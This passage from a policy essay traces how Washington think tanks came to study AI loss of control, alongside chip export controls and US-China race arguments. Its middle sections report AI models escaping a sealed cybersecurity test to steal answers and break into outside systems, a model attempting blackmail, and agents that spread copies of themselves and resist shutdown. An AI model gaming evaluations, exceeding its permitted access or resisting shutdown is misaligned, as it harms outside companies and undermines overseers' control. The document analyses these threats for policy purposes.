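|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Finishing tasks that take people a long time; handling vaguely defined work; learning new facts and skills on the job | Hard to turn into a measurement |
| Tests of research skill | Benchmarks for engineering, experiments, ideas and strategy | Unlike real working conditions |
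| Signs inside companies | Spending, hiring, the size of tasks given to AI, the gap between internal and public models | May arrive late, and companies may keep them secret |

They ranked tests of research skill in four levels, with engineering at the bottom, then experiments, then ideas, and strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. Good evidence about those two skills might appear only shortly before AI could do all the research, so they suggested watching how quickly AI improved at engineering and experiments.

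Three indicators seemed especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already tracked; what researchers inside the companies say about their own work; and the speed of research. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to train a model of a certain quality and this year's need 25, the methods have become four times more efficient. If such gains come faster after a company hands more research to AI, AI may be the reason.

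The participants did not agree on strong policy recommendations. They generally favored transparency, but Toner and colleagues warned that strict disclosure laws could backfire. Some participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and a legal duty to disclose might lead the companies' lawyers to restrict that sharing. The report also mentions protection for whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who saw something alarming but legal might say nothing.

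Toner and colleagues also urged policymakers to consider whether their rules covered models that companies use only internally. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, might not cover internal use outside the EU. Six months later, an unreleased American model helped attack another company.

### CSIS changes hosts

In February 2026 Allen devoted a 94-minute episode of the podcast, one of its longest, to the second *International AI Safety Report*. His guests were Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, and Stephen Casper, who wrote its section on technical safeguards. They discussed how the new edition compared with the first, its findings on safeguards, and its implications for policy. Allen was willing to give the subject time when there was a major report to discuss.

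Apart from an interview with investors, his next two episodes about American AI policy covered a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military AI. In April he announced he was leaving, and Mehta took over as host on May 28. Mehta's first episode was about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and an executive order that President Trump had postponed. Trump signed the order, a response to Anthropic's Mythos, on June 2. Mehta had worked at OpenAI, but nothing in his first weeks as host suggested that the podcast would focus on loss of control.

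### The summer of 2026

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that two of its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more powerful unreleased model.

The models had been working on a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment. According to Toner, they concluded that the best way to get a high score was to break out and steal the answers.

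CSIS repeated Hugging Face's statement that it had "detected and deflected" the attack, but Toner's account sounds more serious. She wrote that once inside, the models took thousands of actions over several days to expand their access. People did stop them, so this was not a lasting loss of control, but several days is a long time for an intruder to remain active, and it is debatable how "readily" anyone regained control.

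Anthropic then reported that a review of its cybersecurity tests had found three cases since April in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to outside companies. Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported similar incidents.

OpenAI's models were working to get past their containment. They got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, according to an article published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Anthropic's containment, by contrast, was partly missing because of human error. Its models used an internet connection that an outside vendor should not have given them. In both cases, the models then entered computer systems without permission.

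CSET already had people who could explain this. Lieu's article quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, one of the lead drafters of *When AI Builds AI*, who said vulnerable systems had become "so easy" to find "that an AI system can accidentally discover them". As in 2021, much of CSET's public work on the subject depended on Toner. She commented for a Washington Post article on August 10, according to CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). On August 18 she gave the New York Times an interview on companies' ability to monitor and control their models, which CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) lists under the newspaper's headline. CSET also lists her comments in TIME, WIRED and Axios and on Australian television.

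### What Toner proposed

In her Fortune essay, published on July 28, Toner called it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent one. She faulted policymakers for focusing on when models are released. The Trump administration had recently begun to require, in practice, that companies test their most advanced models before release. But companies use these models internally for some time before releasing them, and the Hugging Face attack happened during that period. No existing policy on frontier AI would have required either company to tell the public, or even the government, about the attack.

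Toner argued that governments should therefore oversee AI companies less like software vendors and more like laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where the work is dangerous even if nobody sells the product. As a modest first step, she proposed that companies run the current pre-release tests on their best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they planned to release them.

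For the longer term, she borrowed ideas from other industries. Bank regulators place permanent teams of examiners inside major banks. Biologists have agreed on levels of protection for materials of different risk. Companies in several industries must report incidents so that others can learn from their accidents.

Toner's July essay builds on the January report, which had listed the gap between internal and public models as worth tracking. But the report offered options and described a divided group of experts. Toner wrote in her own name, could cite a real attack, and told policymakers what to do first.

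### The August 24 event

On August 24 the Wadhwani AI Center and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) held a two-hour event on containment failures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, gave the keynote. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face explained the attack on his company. Mehta then moderated a panel with Toner, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold and Matt Pearl, who runs CSIS's program on strategic technologies.

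Arnold said that the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" and that voluntary reports from companies were not enough, as LawAI (2026) recounted after the event. He wanted four things in place before the next major incident:

- a legal duty to report incidents;
- the power to investigate serious ones;
- a better view of how companies use their models internally;
- a clear plan for how the government would respond.

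The panel's topics show what the speakers thought governments could usefully discuss. According to the timestamps in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, they spent about 12 of 56 minutes on incident reporting, including how to make companies comply and how to prevent abuse of the reporting system. They spent nearly six minutes on legal liability, including who is responsible when an AI agent commits a crime, and three and a half on competition between the United States and China. They also discussed the government's shortage of technical staff and how employees of AI companies informally restrain their employers.

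None of the listed topics covered why the models had cheated or how to train models that would not. CSIS's announcement had described the problem as one of "security risks around model development, training, and evaluation". Described that way, loss of control resembles a data breach, which officials can act on because Washington already has agencies, lawyers and congressional subcommittees for it. But a reporting rule applies after a model has misbehaved, and it helps prevent the next escape only if developers learn how to fix what went wrong.

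On the same day, Mehta published *Out of Bounds*, a paper about what the US government should do. *Out of Bounds* argues that the incidents call for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university. Mehta's reason for government action is systems that escape control, which Mehta's predecessor, Allen, didn't mention when he proposed licensing advanced models three years earlier, in 2023.

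At CSET, Arnold and Toner had asked the government in 2021 to collect reports of AI accidents. In 2025 Hoffmann called for mandatory reporting in a study of AI harm (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*). CSET had developed the proposal for everyday failures, but it suited escaped agents just as well, so the center already had a remedy to offer when officials started asking for one.

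### Counting podcast episodes

The topics of *AI Policy Podcast* episodes give a rough measure of how much CSIS's focus changed. The table sorts episodes by the first subject in their titles, or by their descriptions where a title is unclear. "Safety of advanced AI" covers the dangers of the most capable models and the rules or agencies meant to deal with them. The count omits Allen's farewell and a tribute to a co-host who had died.

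| Main subject | September 2024 to June 11, 2026 | July 9 to September 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | 6 | 6 |
| Chips, trade and competition with China | 20 | 0 |
| Military and national security uses | 7 | 0 |
| Other AI law and policy, including summits | 25 | 3 |
| Other subjects, such as jobs and energy | 11 | 1 |
| **Total** | **69** | **10** |

The share of episodes about safety rose from about one in eleven to six in ten. The six earlier safety episodes covered the executive order inspired by Mythos, the international safety report, a California law, the EU's code of practice, the renamed safety institute, and protecting models from hackers and thieves. None of them was mainly about a model escaping its developer's control, but four of the six later ones were.

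Ten episodes is a small sample, and the method understates the continuing interest in China. A new Chinese model and the end of export controls on Anthropic came second in the titles of two July episodes. The podcast also follows the news, so its topics reflect what CSIS's hosts thought listeners wanted to hear about that week more than what the center's researchers were studying.

The timing suggests that events mattered more than the change of host. The episodes about escaped models began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and eight weeks after Allen's successor took over. Allen would probably have covered the attack too, though he might have spent more of the summer on chips.

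### What stayed the same

Most of CSET did not change. None of its seven research teams in 2025 was devoted to frontier AI or safety. The closest was the cybersecurity team, which employed Shea-Blymyer and planned to discuss the "opportunities and limitations of agentic AI" in 2026. The governance team planned to study state laws and how good governance could make democracies more competitive.

Only one of the 16 highlights CSET listed for 2025 mentions AI safety, and it records that three researchers attended a conference. In April 2025 CSET held its first spring symposium, on "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The keynote speaker was Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, who joined the center's new advisory board that October, a month after Toner's appointment.

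Toner's list of priorities for 2026 starts with "doubling down" on the American and Chinese technology industries. The second and third priorities are the responsible use of AI for national security and Project ATLAS, which uses language models to find patterns in scientific research. The fourth is "expanding our focus" on the security and governance of frontier AI. The order may not reflect importance, but CSET planned to add to its work on frontier AI without cutting back on China.

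CSIS also kept covering its older subjects. Between the episodes on escaped models, Mehta interviewed guests about AI policy in Japan and about the economy.

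## Do other Washington think tanks show which explanation holds?

Evidence from CSIS and CSET alone cannot show which of the four explanations holds, because too much changed at both centers at about the same time. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are useful comparisons because both advise the same Congress and Defense Department as CSIS and CSET, and both took money from Open Philanthropy. RAND is based in California but has a large office near the Pentagon. CNAS published Danzig's *Technology Roulette*.

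If either of the other two think tanks wrote about loss of control well before CSIS and CSET did, client demand can't be the whole reason CSIS and CSET wrote so little. If all four started writing about it only after the same events, new evidence probably mattered more than which people each think tank employed.

### RAND moved first

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre, who runs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, testified about AGI to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Most of the five problems concern what people or countries might do with AGI, but one is that AI systems could become autonomous enough to be independent actors in the world,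 which is close to loss of control. RAND also published a paper that year on emergency planning for loss-of-control incidents, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues.

Mitre testified ten months before CSET published *When AI Builds AI* and seventeen months before Mehta published *Out of Bounds* at CSIS.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had become RAND's president in July 2022. RAND also had donors who worried about AI risk. One of its studies of AGI lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna), Longview and Founders Pledge among the donors who helped pay for it, and acknowledges Matheny's support. RAND "independently initiated" the study, meaning no client commissioned it. That is unusual at RAND, where government agencies pay for most of the research.

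By March 2025 at least a few senators evidently wanted to hear about AGI. But Mitre was presenting research RAND had already done, much as CSET had once presented its chip research. CSIS and CSET dealt with the same Senate and could have tried the same approach with AGI.

RAND also found a method that didn't depend on incidents. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of "Day After" games for policymakers, executives and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how the players receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of much larger changes to come from AI. Someone playing the national security adviser then leads them through what the scenario means.

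A game like this can't show that the crisis is likely. Mitre and Predd concede in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the threshold for AGI is "unknown, potentially unknowable". But a game can reveal that none of the players knows which agency would be in charge, which is worth finding out even if the crisis is very unlikely. CSET could have run such a game in 2019, so its standards of evidence were an obstacle mainly to the research it preferred, which started from data.

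Matheny's career is the closest thing here to a controlled experiment. When CSET opened, he told people to worry about AI systems being brittle rather than powerful. Six years later, RAND, under his leadership, asked senators about a model that could match a million programmers. He was still trying to persuade many of the same officials, and some of the same donors still funded his work. The most obvious difference is in the AI systems, since ChatGPT came out four months after he arrived at RAND.

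Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, has a theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. Schneider thinks China's progress in AI was "completely off the radar" for the donors until someone they trusted persuaded them to fund work on it. If he is right, a leader's background doesn't determine a think tank's agenda, because Matheny took a China agenda to donors who cared about AI risk and later backed AGI research at an institution that depended on defense contracts.

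### CNAS looked much like CSET

CNAS's first publication on loss of control is harder to date, because the answer depends on how broadly the term is defined. In Danzig's broad sense, CNAS published on it in 2018, before CSET existed. His report shows that a former Secretary of the Navy, at least, could put the phrase in a subtitle that early and still be taken seriously in Washington.

Open Philanthropy kept paying for related work at CNAS. It gave $101,187 for a working group on the risks of militarized AI, and in October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security. A three-year grant of $5,149,398 supported work on AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*. Scharre, who had helped set the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems before joining CNAS, took charge of its research in April 2021.

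In August 2022, CNAS announced a project on "AI safety and stability", also with Open Philanthropy's support (CNAS 2022). Its first listed aim was to anticipate and prevent "catastrophic AI failures". That phrase could cover loss of control, but the announcement is about military systems that break down or provoke a dangerous reaction from a rival. Scharre called the technology "powerful but brittle", much as Matheny had in 2019.

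The project's publications resemble CSET's too. CNAS's page for the project, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, listed 34 of them in fall 2026. They deal with chip smuggling, nuclear stability, military testing, biological weapons and above all China. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about AI that people cannot stop. The closest is probably *Catalyzing Crisis*, which is about AI and catastrophe.

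In April 2025, a month after Mitre's testimony, CNAS released *Promethean Rivalry*, by Bill Drexel. It treats catastrophic risk as one of four areas in which the United States and China compete, and concludes that America should extend its lead as far as possible. Drexel also recommends pursuing diplomacy on AI safety, but "more discreetly" than on military AI (CNAS, 2025).

A donor concerned about AI safety got roughly the same mix of work from CNAS as from CSET, even though CNAS, unlike CSET, was not part of a university and had no large team translating Chinese documents. CSET's university and translation team probably affected which China papers it wrote, but they can't be the main reason it wrote so little about loss of control.

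### *Sovereign Agents*

In late October 2026, CNAS turned to loss of control in the narrow sense with *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. The most detailed summary is a jokey blog post by an AI agent, Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, so the finer points deserve some caution. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) gives the same central argument, that agents which never stop are more dangerous than agents which go rogue on one task.

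According to Hermes, Hayum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that run outside human control. A *persistent* agent is still pursuing a fixed goal, such as finishing a test. A *sovereign* agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To count as minimally sovereign, it must be able to do two things: keep itself running on some computer, and revise its own goals. Five further abilities make it more dangerous:

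- acquiring resources;
- spreading copies of itself;
- coordinating those copies;
- resisting shutdown;
- improving itself.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were only persistent under this scheme. Hayum and colleagues treat that attack and similar escapes that summer, including one that Google DeepMind disclosed, as warning shots. They write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." They want AI companies to test for sovereign agents, and Congress to make whoever releases one liable for the harm it causes.

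Before the report, CNAS also received a grant of $156,770 to help the government detect and respond to misaligned AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*. That is about 3 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave CNAS for AI governance, but it was specifically for work on misaligned AI. Founders Pledge chose CNAS partly because several former staff members had taken senior national security jobs. Open Philanthropy funded CSET for much the same reason.

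Founders Pledge wanted CNAS to explore, among other ideas, adapting existing crisis plans to AI incidents. *Sovereign Agents* proposes a body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and researchers worked together against a computer worm. The grant may well have led to the report, though the resemblance could be a coincidence.

CNAS also announced three appointments to its AI program in December 2025, including that of Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's technology office (CNAS, 2025). Egan had come from the Australian prime minister's department, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025). People with ordinary government careers could evidently write about runaway AI once they had a reason to.

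Scharre and the main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, both stayed. But the project's description changed between 2022 and 2026, and it now includes "risks of future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems". At some point, the word "safety" in the project's name also became "security".

### The four centers compared

The last column gives each center's first substantial work on loss of control in the narrow sense, not Danzig's.

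| Center | Main clients | Safety-motivated funding | Leadership | First substantial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Congress, federal agencies | Open Philanthropy, about $105 million | Matheny, then Murdick; Toner from 2025 | January 2026 |
| CSIS | Congress, US and allied governments | None known for its AI center | Allen; Mehta from 2025 | August 2026 |
| RAND | Defense Department, other agencies | Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and others | Matheny from 2022 | March 2025 |
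| CNAS | Defense Department, Congress | Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge | Scharre heads research from 2021 | October 2026 |

The centers have similar clients but started work on loss of control as much as nineteen months apart. RAND's early start is therefore the clearest evidence that client demand was not the only cause. RAND also began before any model had escaped, which suggests that a security think tank did not have to wait for incidents.

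The demand and evidence explanations fit CSIS equally well, and better than the others. CSIS had no safety-minded donor pushing the subject, and it published within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, when Congress was asking questions. The change of director explains less, since Mehta had been director for about nine months by then.

The example of CNAS weakens the leadership explanation, because the same person ran its research before and after the change. It also shows that money from a donor worried about AI risk did not reliably lead to work on loss of control. CSET is an even clearer example of this, because it received about twenty times as much of that money as CNAS did. Open Philanthropy was willing to support AGI research at RAND, so by 2025 at least, it did not generally want to keep security think tanks from working on the subject.

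Other institutions addressed loss of control between RAND's testimony and the summer of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting at which two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed AGI and possible loss of control with experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* described warning signs and criticized people in AI policy for often treating the risk as close to science fiction. In January, by contrast, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed an event on an AI summit in India and a podcast episode about xAI and a New York safety bill.

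Laboratory results may have prompted some of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* cites tests from May 2025 in which an Anthropic model attempted blackmail and tried to write self-propagating worms. CSET held its workshop on automated AI research two months later. RAND can't have been reacting to the tests, because Mitre had already testified, but it was responding to several years of rapid progress in AI.

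RAND and CSET, the two centers that took up loss of control before the escapes, each had safety-minded donors and a senior person who had thought about AI risk for years, Matheny at RAND and Toner at CSET. CNAS had the donors, but its head of research was best known for work on autonomous weapons. CSIS had neither the donors nor such a person. Yet in 2019 CSET had the donors and both Matheny and Toner, and it still wrote about brittle systems. Money and leadership seem to have affected which centers took up the subject early once AI had become much more capable, but to have mattered less before then.

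### Why the comparison can't settle it

That account uses three causes to explain only four cases, so the pattern could be due to chance. The cases also aren't independent, since Matheny led two of the centers and Open Philanthropy funded three. RAND is also far larger than the others, so it might have started early on almost any new subject.

The order also depends on which papers count. If Danzig's report counts, CNAS came first by almost seven years, and a grant paid for that particular work. If a general discussion of AGI doesn't count, RAND's first paper is the one on emergency planning, which still puts RAND ahead of CSET.

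Publication dates are weak evidence of when anyone decided to start a paper, and those decisions were private. CSIS or CNAS may have considered a paper on loss of control years earlier and dropped it for reasons that would strongly favor one explanation. *Sovereign Agents* appeared about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, but a think tank report can easily take longer than that to write, so Hayum and colleagues may have started it before the first model got out.

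## Did research on competition with China help or hurt AI safety?

CSET's research on chips may have affected AI safety more than its papers on safety did, because officials acted on the chip research. Supporters of export controls say the controls gave the United States time it can use to develop AI carefully, while critics say they intensified a race in which nobody feels able to do that. The debate became much more concrete in September 2026, when the head of a leading American AI company asked the whole industry to slow down.

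### What a lead can buy

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

The two requests fit together because a company needs a lead to take time for testing without falling behind. On this view, export controls are useful because they stop China from closing the gap while American companies slow down. Neither Khan at CSET nor Allen at CSIS had made this argument. Khan's 2021 paper was about misuse by the Chinese government, and Allen wanted the United States to stay ahead. But their work could have helped safety in this way whether or not they intended it to.

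In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. To see how long a leader could slow down before losing such a lead, suppose the best American laboratory is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, and both normally progress at the same speed. If the American laboratory stops completely, its rival catches up in nine months. If it works at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts 18 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's.

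All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Usable lead | Longest full stop | Longest time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month lead over China | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| The same lead, but the laboratory keeps three months in reserve | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Smaller lead over China, without export controls | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Chinese spies copy the newest model | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
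| An American competitor is two months behind and won't slow down | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |

In this example, export controls allow five extra months of complete pause. But if a second American company is close behind and keeps going, the leading company can stop for only two months before losing its lead, and it may decide not to stop at all. The United States would then still have a nine-month lead over China without having used any of it for safety.

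Competition between American companies is the most realistic of these problems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that a handful of companies were racing for customers and investors, and called this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

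Theft could end the US lead even faster. In September 2025 Toner told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. A company that rushes to stay ahead may therefore produce research that its Chinese rivals can use.

The US lead would last much longer if China slowed down too. If laboratories in both countries worked at half speed, the gap between them would not close. Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that anyone considering a pause needs to get serious about Chinese restraint in return.

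### Measuring the lead in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argued that America's advantage in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research. Parrack put the compute advantage over China at about nine to one. One leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimated that this would make research about 1.9 times faster if both had equally capable AI, because running ten experiments at once does not produce results ten times as fast.

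This changes the example, which assumed that both laboratories normally progress at the same speed. If a laboratory that is normally 1.9 times as fast as its rival slowed to half speed, it would still move at 95 percent of the rival's pace. It would lose only a twentieth of a month of its lead each month, so a nine-month lead would last 180 months, or 15 years. The estimate isn't reliable that far ahead, but it shows that a lead can last much longer when it comes from a continuing difference in speed than when it is a fixed head start.

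Parrack also considered how much compute each country would have left for other uses. Say China has one unit of compute and the United States nine. If China spends half a unit on research and an American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The surplus could run AI systems in the economy or the military, or go to safety research.

This is probably the best argument that the research on chips helped safety, since chip controls protect the advantage that Parrack wants to use. The argument depends on the controls continuing to work and on other American companies slowing down too. Anthropic has an interest in the controls because they handicap its Chinese competitors. In May 2026, it argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

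### Counting chips

Chips could also help governments check whether companies or countries keep their promises. Cottier and Bye (2026) wrote about a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* showed how much an outsider can learn without anyone's permission.

They bought satellite images and looked for cooling equipment, because AI chips produce a lot of heat. Blurred colors in the images showed that some of the cooling fans were turning. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings to estimate that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

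The 90 percent range for that figure is 36,000 to 141,000. An inspector using this method would notice if Huawei built a data center the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has 14 times as much compute. But the inspector could easily miss Huawei doubling the number of chips inside the existing buildings.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen recommended two ways to locate individual chips. One is physical inspection. The other is cheaper and uses pings, short signals that a chip has to answer. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server and cannot be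 in Beijing.

Feldgoise and colleagues wanted to catch smugglers, but a government could use the same technique to check compliance with an agreement to limit compute, which Parrack suggests as one way to slow AI development. So CSET's work on enforcing export controls may turn out to help AI safety.

The United States has already tried a safety rule based on compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

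A compute threshold like this gets weaker as methods improve, because an equally capable model will later need less compute and may fall below it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly objects to relying on hardware alone, and recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on how people may query the models and checks on who can access them through the cloud.

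### Friends in government

CSET's supporters can also claim that it put people who understood AI risk close to power. Former CSET researchers did reach such positions and helped write the October 2022 export controls, but it is harder to show that they made policy safer. One of them, Ben Buchanan, was advising the White House on AI when Biden signed the AI executive order, which is at least consistent with their having made policy safer.

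Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the National Security Council and later to Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the one point to remember from the hearing was that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly or decisively enough. His advice may have been good for safety, since someone who wants to use a lead to be more cautious would also want to protect it, but someone who only wanted to win would have given the same advice.

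### Who started the race?

The main critics think the idea of a race did the damage. Transformer's article on how companies sold that idea to Washington draws on research its writer did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In such a race, the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. He thinks the idea could also become self-fulfilling, because if American officials believe that China is racing and speed up, Chinese officials may see this and do the same.

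Transformer found little sign that Beijing was racing toward AGI. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop it. The government also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which would be expected in an all-out effort. But CSET's own China team sees a more determined rival. A December 2025 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, listed on CSET's *Compete* page, treats China's work on robots as a path to AGI.

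Companies have cited competition with China to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his explanation was mostly about which models it covered. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the same argument against Amodei within days of his essay.

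CSET deserves less of the blame for this than the article might suggest. Transformer names CSET, RAND and Eric Schmidt among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. But companies evidently did not need a think tank to give them the idea of invoking competition with China. Transformer also reports that in 2017, two years before CSET opened, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

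Some of those who warned about China also opposed the export controls that CSET's researchers had worked on. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own chips, and Nvidia called the controls "misguided". It would be odd to hold CSET responsible for lobbyists who used the race with China to weaken both safety rules and export controls.

Transformer discloses that it shares a funder with CSET, so this criticism comes from people who are close to CSET's original supporters and might have been expected to defend it.

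*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) raises a more general worry about races, that a country can gain an advantage by deploying a dangerous technology early while much of the harm from an accident falls on others. It cites a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expected the greatest danger just after AI makes something new possible, during a "break-in period" of errors and misunderstandings. A country that feels it is losing has a reason to deploy before that period is over. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, says that framing AI development as a race "corrodes safety by rewarding speed over caution".

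Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the story of a US-China AI race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". This is hard to test at CSET. Chips made up a small part of its output, and in July 2026 the team that studies how to track them published Colin Shea-Blymyer's explanation of why AI systems misbehave. The race story is more likely to have drawn officials' attention away from safety than CSET's, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on officials.

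### CSET's own disagreements

CSET's staff never agreed on whether there was a race to win. In 2023, when Congress was beginning to worry about ChatGPT, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that China was weaker in AI than Americans feared and that the United States could regulate its companies without losing its lead. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they quoted several current and former technology executives who had said the opposite. Hannas and Chang answered them at the Senate that December by asking how long the lead would last.

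This work used research on China to argue for caution, as Ding often does. *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* describes misconceptions that he tries to correct by translating Chinese scholars and bloggers for American readers.

Toner has also criticized the export controls. She told Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" on their goal, because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. She thought the original case, for controlling chipmaking equipment, was sound because it would slow China's own industry at a true bottleneck, but that the government then focused too much on the chips themselves and controlled the equipment poorly. Khan had also advised in 2021 that most commercial chip sales should continue. If the policy went wrong where it departed from CSET's advice, that is a weak reason to blame the advice, although some of the officials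 who departed from it were former CSET staff.

Toner also rejected the word "race". A race has a finish line, and she thought AI would have one only if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a permanent lead. She considered a long competition at least as plausible. People who assume that the winner takes everything will accept risks that make no sense in a long competition.

Lohn, who now works at CSET, asked what a winner would get. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, he wrote that a country has to develop AI, deploy it, and then gain some specific advantage over a competitor from it. The country also needs a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into something worth having even though the competitor will try to stop it.

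Any step between building better AI and gaining an advantage over a rival can fail. For example, a country might build the world's best AI for breaking into computers, but its enemy could take the important ones offline. Lohn examined eight kinds of advantage, using examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields, and found that AI could be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expected some decisive advantages, but thought bottlenecks and countermeasures would limit their number. A lead in AI might also be too small and brief to provide many.

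He then set out six theories of victory. The United States has mainly relied on dominance, which means being strong enough to impose its will. Export controls are a form of denial, which means keeping an adversary from reaching its goals. In a third theory, cooperation, competitors share supply chains and rewards.

If Lohn is right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than talk of a race implies. But his argument also weakens the case for export controls, since a brief, narrow lead is worth less effort to protect.

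Effective altruists have argued on their online forum about the influence of CSET, which was founded with money from their movement. One participant remembered CSET under Matheny as strongly opposed to escalation with China. According to this participant, CSET's early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and people in the movement supported the work because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely.

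Another replied that export controls were a central example of hostility toward China, and that the main motive in everything they had written about the controls was to beat China in AI. The first participant partly agreed and called their effect ambiguous. Some supporters had liked the controls because they held China back without directly speeding up American AI.

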